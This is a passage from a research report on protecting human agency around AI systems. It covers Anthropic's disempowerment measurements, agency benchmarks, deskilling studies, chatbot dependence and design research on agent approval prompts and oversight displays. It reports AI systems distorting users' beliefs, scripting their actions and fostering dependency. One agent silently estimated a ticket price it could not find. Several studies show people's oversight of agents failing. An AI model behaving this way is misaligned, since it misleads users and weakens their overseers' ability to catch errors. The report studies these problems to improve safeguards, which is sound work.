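- Value judgment distortion potential, as when she asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
- Action distortion potential, as when she lets the chatbot script her side of a break-up.

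A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, reliance, and vulnerability. Disempowerment potential generally rose with each of these.

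Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Roughly one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

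About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use. A single average would therefore mostly reflect programmers' conversations. If relationships and lifestyle made up 5 percent of conversations and their rate doubled to 16 percent, the overall rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points.

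The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had done something that didn't fit their values, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." One example was sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

#### How far to trust the grader

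Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. Mistakes by the grader could instead make the figures too high. Suppose 500 of a million conversations are severe, and the grader finds them all but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would report about 1,500, three times the true number.

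In tests against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the grader's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The grader is a Claude model judging other Claude models, and might miss the same things they do. The paper warns against treating its rates as precise. They are more useful for comparing subjects, or for tracking one product over time with the same grader.

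A trend can still be hard to interpret. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. New models came out around that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, people may have submitted fewer complaints about them, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

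#### Users liked it

For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were also above average where someone had actually adopted a distorted belief, but well below average where people had acted against their own values, probably because many of those users had noticed and regretted it.

This is a problem for any company that measures success by user satisfaction. A user who is told that she is right about her colleagues may leave happy. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training according to what people tend to prefer. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. So training on preferences may not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to fix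 it.

The paper suggests remedies, including chatbots that periodically check in with users and training that accounts for long-term outcomes. It reports measurements but doesn't set a rate above which Anthropic would have to adopt any of these remedies.

### Testing the model's behaviour

A deployer can also test the model directly, without waiting for users to be harmed. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench*, which has 500 test messages for each of six behaviours they think support agency. One AI model wrote the messages and another graded the replies, starting at ten points and deducting for faults. For example, a student asks for help with a statistics problem but asks not to be told the answer. A model that gives the answer loses seven points.

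The table shows average scores across 25 models, the newest of which were current in 2025.

| Behaviour | What the test looks for | Average | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks when the request lacks crucial information | 24.2% | 12 older models scored under 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an odd preference, such as one for palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
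| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% | xAI highest, at 50.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Helps a student think without giving the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

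Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest at leaving odd preferences alone, which is a good reason not to combine the six scores into one. The drop in the last row matters most for monitoring. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent on social boundaries, and Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. A company that upgraded a homework helper from the older model to the newer one might have made it much more companionable without intending to. Running the same tests before every upgrade would have revealed the change.

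Whether the lower score is worse depends on the product. Some people want an AI companion, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a model built for that purpose would score badly by design. They also asked 468 people to grade some of the replies. The AI grader agreed with the average human score more closely (0.58) than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.32), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People clearly differ on what supports their agency.

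The tests are in English. Each consists of a single message, so they can't detect dependence that builds up over months. Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to treat the scores as targets. A model trained to raise its score for clarifying questions could easily start asking unnecessary ones, even when the request is as simple as converting ounces to grams.

### Skill without the AI

An override or an off switch is much less useful to people who can no longer do the work themselves. The best-known field evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the large intestine. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen.

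In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

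That would be a serious loss, but the study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. It also notes that two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

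A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among doctors after a period of using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

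| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with AI, but their results afterwards, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

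The two studies also measured different situations. Doctors in Poland were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while doctors in Norway no longer had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Even so, it would matter if a hospital's AI system suddenly failed, because its doctors would have been using AI until then, like those in Poland. A hospital could monitor this by having doctors do a random share of procedures without AI, though it would have to weigh that against any benefit those patients missed.

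#### Randomised experiments on skill

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about cause, though on much simpler tasks. The researchers randomly gave some of their 1,222 American participants an AI assistant for a series of problems, then took it away without warning for the last three.

| Experiment | Solved without AI: had AI earlier | Solved without AI: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
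|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap, because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and an AI assistant could help weak participants pass. The improved design screened everyone beforehand, and the gap in solving shrank to six points. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

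In that second experiment, 61 percent of the people who had the assistant said they had mostly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, while people who had used it for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had it. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that hints are safer. A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues gives better evidence because it compared two versions of an assistant. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports that students who practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on later exams without it, and that a version that gave hints eliminated the decline, but Liu and colleagues say the same version only partly reduced the harm.

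The sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. The comparison group had just practised by themselves, so some of the gap may reflect practice the other group missed rather than skill it lost. Missing practice might harm someone learning a job as much as losing skill would, but it is less of a concern for an experienced receptionist, at least in a session this short.

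These results suggest that when a skill indicator falls, the product could offer hints before answers or give people feedback on their own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback reduced how much of the work people handed to the AI. Not every lost skill needs a response. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A useful test is whether somebody needs the skill to notice that the system is wrong or to carry on without the system.

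### Dependence, and wanting what one no longer enjoys

Dependence on AI is hard to measure with questionnaires. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing questionnaires didn't closely match participants' own reports, particularly those that relied on time spent. For example, someone who uses a chatbot for six hours a day at work may feel no attachment to it.

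*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which examined people's conversations with AI companions, found that emotional dependence often appeared alongside harm to the relationship, but it is hard to tell which came first. One participant confided in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else", and such loneliness may lead to dependence as well as result from it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a chatbot. They made the versions by adjusting one model's internal activity, and these ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation.

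At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. A company that tested both versions for a day would choose the relationship-seeking one and overestimate how much its customers would like it a month later.

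About 23 percent of participants wanted their chatbot more over time while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, one more person would show this pattern. This is a statistical pattern over four weeks, not a diagnosis. Individual users could not detect it in themselves, and a provider would need hundreds of users in each group to see it.

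The warmer versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. In a smaller trial, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises, 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. That trial also found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Because these results are averages, a few very vulnerable people could still have been harmed. The results also suggest that monitoring only users' wellbeing would have missed the growing attachment.

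### When a system does what people intend

Most of the systems above did what their users asked. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that the danger comes from doing so. People form their intentions partly in response to what they see, including the system's own suggestions, but engineers often define a safe AI system as one that matches human intentions, as if those were fixed. A system built to satisfy people can therefore succeed either by serving their wants or by shifting those wants towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

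Suppose a clinic's assistant learns to offer a patient fewer appointments because she usually takes the first one. After a year it offers only one, and she takes it. Every booking matched her intention, and the assistant hasn't lied to her or sought any power over her, but she has stopped thinking about which doctor she would like to see.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated people as simple learning programs that received recommendations from a truthful, non-coercive AI. Small random biases grew over repeated interactions. An AI that could affect the simulated people's values changed those values drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The researchers conclude that designers should make preserving agency a separate goal and penalise its loss directly.

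A system learns from the intentions people express, and few people think to say that they want to keep their agency. The paper anticipates the objection that people already intend to keep it, which is right in principle. A patient who asks for an appointment surely doesn't want the system to gradually stop showing them the alternatives. But the thumbs-up ratings for disempowering conversations suggest how easily that intention goes unexpressed.

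Other objections are harder to answer. A person's choices also narrow as she learns what she likes, and few people would call settling on a favourite doctor a loss of agency. Simulations with simple programs can show that a mechanism is possible but not how strongly it affects people. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to play a larger part in judging people's long-term agency. If a system refuses a patient's request in order to protect her later choices, it takes a decision away from her, perhaps wrongly. Monitoring is a more modest answer because it can reveal that people's choices are narrowing and leave them to decide whether they mind.

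Some narrowing is invisible even to the person affected. Sharma and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI assistance makes people's work more alike. For example, 300 job applicants might each be pleased with their improved cover letter, while the employer receives 300 letters that sound the same and stops reading them. Somebody has to compare users with one another to detect this.

### A worked limit for a writing tool

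Suppose a company sells a tool that drafts personal messages to relatives, landlords and partners, and wants to know whether users end up sending things they don't mean. If it asked them straight away, their answers would mostly reflect relief at having finished, so it waits a week and asks a random sample of them, "Would you still send this message as it was?"

People also regret some messages they write themselves, so the company switches off complete drafts for a randomly chosen tenth of users, with their agreement, and asks them the same question. Its indicator is the percentage who regret a message with drafting on minus the percentage who regret one with it off. A general change in how people feel about their messages would affect both groups and largely cancel out.

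In a trial before launch, 4 percent of people without the feature regretted their messages, compared with 4.5 percent of people with it. The difference of 0.5 percentage points is the baseline. The company then publishes two limits.

| Extra regret | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | None | Measure again next month |
| 2 to 5 points | The tool asks for the user's main point before it drafts anything | One week |
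| Over 5 points | Complete drafts of personal messages go off for everyone; spelling and translation stay on | One day |

After the stronger response, complete drafts can return only if extra regret is below 2 points in a new trial and someone outside the product team approves.

The company needs enough answers to apply these limits reliably. If around 4 to 6 percent of people report regret, 2,000 answers from each group give a margin of error of about 1.4 points on the difference between the groups. With 200 from each, the margin would be more than 4 points, and the company couldn't tell a result at the lower limit from no effect.

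The indicator protects only part of the sender's agency. It would miss someone who slowly loses the ability to write a difficult message herself. Detecting that loss would take a separate skill test. The indicator also gives no say to the people who receive the messages.

In March, extra regret is 0.9 points and the company takes no action. In April it reaches 2.8, so the tool starts asking for the user's main point first. In May it is 5.4. The company finds that most people have been answering "you decide", and turns off complete drafts the same day. In June it tries a version that lets people write a rough message themselves and then suggests changes. Extra regret in the trial is 1.1 points, and the outside reviewer approves. The feature returns in July with the same two limits.

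## How design research finds out which control people need

The company with the writing tool learned only in May that most people were answering "you decide" when the tool asked for their main point. It could probably have found this out before launch by watching ten people use the tool for an afternoon. Human-centred design research can show whether a safeguard will work for the people who have to use it.

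*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019) divides human-centred design into four activities. Designers study the context of use, which includes the users and their goals, tasks, resources and surroundings. They specify requirements, produce designs and evaluate those designs. They also revise earlier work, because people often can't say what they need until they see a possible solution.

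A technical review of the clinic's assistant would check that the approval prompt appears and that the off switch cuts access to the diary. The assistant could pass this review even if its safeguards don't help anyone. The table gives invented examples of what each activity might add.

| Activity | What it produces | What the clinic might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the context of use | A description of users, tasks and surroundings | The receptionist is usually on the phone when prompts appear |
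| Specify requirements | A list of needs and what the system must do about them | Patients can't object to a rating they never hear about |
| Produce designs | Sketches, mock-ups and working versions | She wants the assistant to ask about cancellations but not confirmations |
| Evaluate the designs | Test results, field reports and long-term monitoring | She finds the stop button, but only after the message has gone |

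ISO asks designers to identify everyone a system can affect, directly or indirectly. It therefore prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred", but acknowledges that people often use the terms interchangeably. At the clinic, for example, a study of users alone would leave out the patients.

### Where people already step in

If people keep interrupting a system at the same point, they probably need a control there. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people each completing 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent, take over and hand control back.

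Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, get the agent to follow their preferences, and help with web pages it couldn't operate. Some also stopped the agent early to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Often they hadn't stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. A settings page completed in advance would have missed these preferences, so people also need a way to redirect the agent while it works.

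Participants also differed in how they intervened. Huq and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users intervened often and passed control back and forth.
- Collaborative users made brief, early corrections and then let the agent continue.

A stop button that ends the task would suit the takeover users but frustrate the collaborative ones, who need a pause button. Twenty people are enough to show that one control won't suit everybody, but too few to tell how common each style is.

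Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in. In a later user study, people rated agents with this ability 36.8 percent more useful. But the approach has a weakness as a safeguard because the model learns from what people do. If users never notice a certain kind of mistake, the agent learns not to ask about it. The researchers also left the hands-off users out of the training data, although people who rarely intervene may be the ones who most need a prompt.

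Interviews can explain why people don't step in. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after the AI had done well for a while. Some did this deliberately, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Interviews will therefore miss some lapses, because people can't report the ones they didn't notice.

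#### Which steps people can't undo

Task analysis breaks a job into steps and records what each one requires and what follows from it. In safeguard design, it is especially useful for finding steps that nobody can reverse.

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, is an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). The agent asks permission before uploading a file but scrolls down a page without asking. Clicking a button might be harmless or might place an order, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval.

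Developers can't always assign these labels correctly from the software alone. An engineer might call cancellation reversible because the clinic's assistant can restore a cancelled appointment in a second. But the receptionist may know that on Mondays someone else takes a free slot within minutes, which the engineer would learn only by going through the task with her. In that case, holding the slot for ten minutes might protect the patient better than another prompt.

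### Whose needs become requirements

After observing people, designers still have to decide whose needs the system must meet. Designers who use value-sensitive design address this by studying what matters to the people a system affects and how its technical features help or hinder them. In participatory design, some of those people help design the system.

The Delft white paper by van de Poel and colleagues describes a related method, Design for Values, in which designers turn each value into something they can build and test. "Respect patients' autonomy" is too vague for the clinic to check, so designers might instead require that any patient whose message the assistant marks as routine can speak to a person the same day.

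Such requirements often conflict. The receptionist wants fewer interruptions, and patients want to reach her more easily. Van de Poel and colleagues describe four ways to handle a conflict:

- Score the options and choose the one with the best overall result.
- Set a minimum for each value and accept a design that meets them all.
- Look for another reasonable interpretation of a value that removes the conflict.
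- Invent a design that avoids it.

For the clinic, a minimum is safer than an overall score, because an overall score could let a large saving of the receptionist's time outweigh a patient's loss of access. A nurse who returns calls twice a day might avoid the conflict, if the clinic can afford one.

*Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy* (Alfrink, 2025), a chapter of the same white paper, proposes seven preliminary principles. Four concern features of the finished system, such as human override. The other three concern the design process: designers should consider how AI is changing people's idea of autonomy, examine how particular systems affect it, and give the people involved a chance to negotiate what they expect.

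Alfrink argues for negotiation on the grounds that autonomy means different things in different settings, so designers can't work out the right features from a general definition. This is persuasive, but Alfrink doesn't say who makes the decision if the negotiation fails. The practice manager pays for the assistant, so the receptionist and the patients have little bargaining power unless the clinic gives them some veto power.

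The same methods could improve the forms that officials complete for impact assessments. In Johnson and Heidari's classroom study, students found problems with existing forms by filling them in. Officials assessing a real system to a deadline would be better test participants. If the designers of Canada's form had watched someone paste the same paragraph about a backlog into six boxes, they could have asked how that person understood each question and then rewritten the questions.

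#### The Human Agency Scale

Surveys can cover far more jobs than observation. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about tasks from their own occupations, and 52 AI experts rated what was feasible. Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement. The clinic examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Meaning | Possible example at the clinic |
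|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone | Sending appointment reminders |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input | Booking routine check-ups |
| H3 | Human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Drafting replies |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task | Sorting messages by urgency |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement | Calming a frightened patient |

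The scale is meant to match the AI's role to the task, so a higher level isn't necessarily better. For example, few receptionists would want to send every reminder by hand.

Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5 percent of the 844 tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9 percent, and the experts thought people should be more involved in the remaining quarter or so. H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The experts rated 16 occupations, including travel agents, as mostly H1.

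A developer who consulted only the experts would remove people from many tasks that workers expect to take part in. But the gap doesn't necessarily mean workers want more control. Shao and colleagues describe the answers as the level workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would happily hand over her invoices but expects the AI to get them wrong might answer H4.

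Another question in the survey is better evidence of what people want. Workers said how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do the task completely. They were positive about 46.1 percent of tasks overall, but only 17.1 percent in arts, design and media. Some workers in that field wanted help with tedious parts of the job but not with creating content.

The experts rated these tasks in the first half of 2025. Agents have improved considerably since, so people are probably necessary for fewer of the tasks now. The scale also measures how much people are involved, but not how. A receptionist at H4 might approve every urgency rating, or she might rank the difficult messages herself and never see the rest. Choosing between those arrangements requires a prototype she can try.

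### Trying out a control before building it

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants use what looks like a working AI system while a hidden researcher operates it. The researcher can ask permission at different moments and see which requests people welcome, before engineers build the system. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) used this method with 20 people in 90-minute sessions. The researchers tested a list of design considerations they had drawn from existing agents and refined with eight practitioners, and they told participants about the hidden operator at the end.

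The hidden operator's common sense limits the method. A researcher playing the clinic's assistant is unlikely to book a child's vaccination for three in the morning. People's reactions to being asked may be realistic, but the study could underestimate how often they will need to intervene.

Mozannar and colleagues tested when people want an AI agent to ask for approval by giving 12 participants a working prototype of the agent Magentic-UI. In hour-long sessions, the participants used it to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices at the same time. Several supported approval prompts for payments, but half thought the agent didn't need permission to add something to a shopping cart. Three disliked having to approve a change of plan they had just requested. Four wanted an option besides "yes" and "no" so they could tell the agent what to do instead.

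Designers could respond to these findings by removing the prompt at the shopping cart, keeping the one at the checkout, and adding a box for other instructions. A technical review would probably have found no fault with the original prompts, because they appeared when they were supposed to.

Magentic-UI also lets people edit the agent's plan before it starts work. Participants often used this to add their preferences, and one called it a favourite feature from a safety perspective. But participants also changed their minds while the agent was running, and the agent didn't always adapt. Approving a plan at the start therefore doesn't replace being able to change it later.

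In a separate test, a language model with extra information about each task simulated the user. The agent's completion rate on 162 tasks rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent, although it asked for help in only 10 percent of them. This suggests that a few well-chosen questions can improve results substantially. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks and, unlike a person, never got bored or distracted.

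People may want control but dislike the work it involves. *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of a tool that limits what personal information a web agent can see, found that users wanted control but detailed control took mental effort. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recorded the view that too much user control undermines the value of having an agent. One solution is to ask only about sensitive information, but designers can't guess what each person considers sensitive. In the Magentic-UI study, two people wanted the convenience of an agent that knew their passwords, while another was uneasy about giving it a zip code.

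### Planting errors

Researchers can plant errors to test whether people catch mistakes with a control, which is a separate question from what they want from it. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had told all the participants that the check covered only basic functions.

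Participants readily found the faults that the check exposed, but they fixed only 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first round. In the second round, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed, they fixed 18 of 35. In 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor safeguard. The time they took was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. But fixing a fault takes time, so making everyone wait longer wouldn't necessarily help.

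Knowledge of the work seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though those groups had only six and seven people. If this applies elsewhere, the clinic should choose a reviewer who is good at recognising urgent messages over one who is good with software.

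The effect of a visible failure also seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These figures come from just 18 people, but if the pattern is real, a yearly training day of alarming examples won't keep a receptionist alert for months. It would be better to attach a warning to the risky message itself, perhaps with a separate check that flags "chest pain" whatever rating the assistant gives.

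#### A redesign that raised false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used several rounds of testing to improve how Magentic-UI's users check its work. It began with 12 people doing the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task produced a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent had logged its steps, but many participants found the log long and repetitive.

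The team then tried three shorter displays with 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written summary with links to evidence. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the summary and 65 percent with the specification.

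Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more revealing, and show that people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. But an agent can take reasonable steps and still misread a price.

The team therefore chose the specification, linked it to the full log and tested the result with 12 new people. The researchers prepared the notes and highlights by hand. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 using the old display. They also identified wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a 7-point scale, up from 3.6.

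The new display showed more evidence and made assumptions clearer, and participants liked it, so a company could easily have released it as an improvement in oversight. Testing showed that it saved some time but might make people more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence, because some of the marks were wrong. The next version could omit the check mark where only the agent has checked the work.

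### Patterns for expert decisions

Some designs are meant to make the reviewer's job easier instead of requiring her to be more careful. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) worry that experts who use AI to help them decide, such as doctors and financial advisers, may lose both the competence to judge for themselves and values that are really their own.

Part of the problem is that AI rarely gives a sign when it fails, so a wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning the user when a case is unlike the data the system learned from, or when the system may have missed a relevant fact. They give the example of NarxCare, which screens patients' medication purchases for signs of opioid addiction and can count painkillers that somebody bought for a pet. A note that a vet wrote the prescription would give the doctor a good reason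 to doubt NarxCare's addiction warning.

Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people and AI separate roles where possible. In a breast-screening study in Sweden, one radiologist and an AI system examined images independently, and a patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. They report that this was more efficient and better at detecting cancer than using two radiologists. The radiologist kept practising the whole skill and didn't have to notice the AI's mistakes.

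The clinic could copy this by letting either the receptionist or the assistant move a message up the queue. But the rule protects patients only because either reviewer can give them more attention. A similar rule that let either an official or an AI system refuse somebody a benefit would make wrongful refusals more likely.

They also propose systems that adapt to a user's values, regular practice without AI to keep skills from fading, and "positive friction", meaning deliberate pauses that encourage people to reflect. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. The writers' opinions tended to shift toward the assistant's. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 percent when it didn't. A pause might not have helped the others much, since they didn't know there was a bias to reflect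 on.

Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for the warnings, the AI-specific training and the friction is still lacking. These are sensible designs to test, preferably with planted errors. Tests should also cover what happens after a reviewer disagrees with the AI. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises, for example, can be labelled as overprescribers and risk losing their licences. Researchers who interviewed these doctors would probably learn that they are afraid to ignore the software, even though a technical review would show that they are free to do so.

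### Limits and replies

People's stated preferences can be a poor guide to what will protect them. In the comparison of displays, participants ranked the original Magentic-UI log as the best for checking answers, although people using it in the earlier sessions had missed important errors. Preferences still matter because they show which decisions people want to make themselves. A receptionist may reasonably want to write condolence messages herself even if the assistant never makes a mistake in one. Researchers can ask people which decisions they want to keep, and can plant errors to test whether a control works.

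Self-reports can also be more useful when researchers compare the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed one hidden fault and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they fixed the fault, by 0.93 points on a 5-point scale. The clinic could use a drop in a receptionist's own ratings as a reason to look more closely, but it shouldn't use the ratings to decide which of two receptionists is more careful.

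A more serious problem is who takes part. Each round of the work on Magentic-UI's displays involved 12 employees of a large technology company. Shao and colleagues asked credit analysts about assessing loan risk but didn't ask loan applicants. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that the workers may have held back for fear of losing their jobs or being watched. ISO's instruction to consider everyone affected doesn't help much if researchers recruit only the people who are easiest to find.

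The clinic could invite patients to test its safeguards. It might show ten of them a reply saying that their message is routine, then ask what they would do if they disagreed. If four don't realise that they can call, the clinic needs to rewrite the reply. It should include people who find the phone or written English difficult, and pay them for their time. Even then, the clinic will struggle to reach patients who have already given up on it.

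Small samples are less of a problem for finding faults than for measuring improvements. If a third of users would misunderstand a button, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of 12 participants will. But a test with 12 people can't show whether 37 correct answers out of 48 is a real improvement over 35.

Rare disasters are much harder to catch. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, a study the size of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which had 216 tasks, would have about a 2 percent chance of including such a failure. Researchers can plant a failure or simulate a power cut, but only if they have thought of that possibility. Tests with one user at a time can also miss problems that appear only at scale, such as Waymo's queue of confirmation requests.

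Planted errors can also make people more alert than they would be at work, so the catch rate in a test may be higher than the real one. ISO 9241-210 doesn't cover health or safety in detail, so a hospital or car company still needs engineers to work out what could go wrong, including combinations of failures that no participant will encounter. Design research can then test whether people can respond to the failures the engineers identify.

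Finally, companies can ignore what they learn. ISO standards are voluntary, and a product manager with a launch date may put off acting on an inconvenient finding. Some companies may never ask people which control they need. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, and 41 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate. Those start-ups evidently had other reasons to build their products, though they weren't necessarily ignoring research.

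A buyer can make findings harder to ignore by agreeing on a pass mark before the test. Suppose the clinic's contract requires receptionists to catch nine out of ten planted urgent messages that the assistant has marked as routine. If they catch only six, the software company has to change the design and test it again before the clinic pays.

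## Choosing a safeguard for a given system

A test with a pass mark of nine out of ten can measure whether the clinic's receptionist catches the assistant's mistakes, but not whether catching them one at a time is the right job for her. If the assistant can cancel four hundred appointments in a minute, she needs a different kind of control, however well she does on the test.

The decision procedure below consists of seven questions about a system. It is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

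| Question | One answer, and where it points | The other answer, and where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be harmed, and can they reach the control? | The user, who can: a setting or override that she holds | Other people, who can't: a duty on the deployer and a way to appeal |
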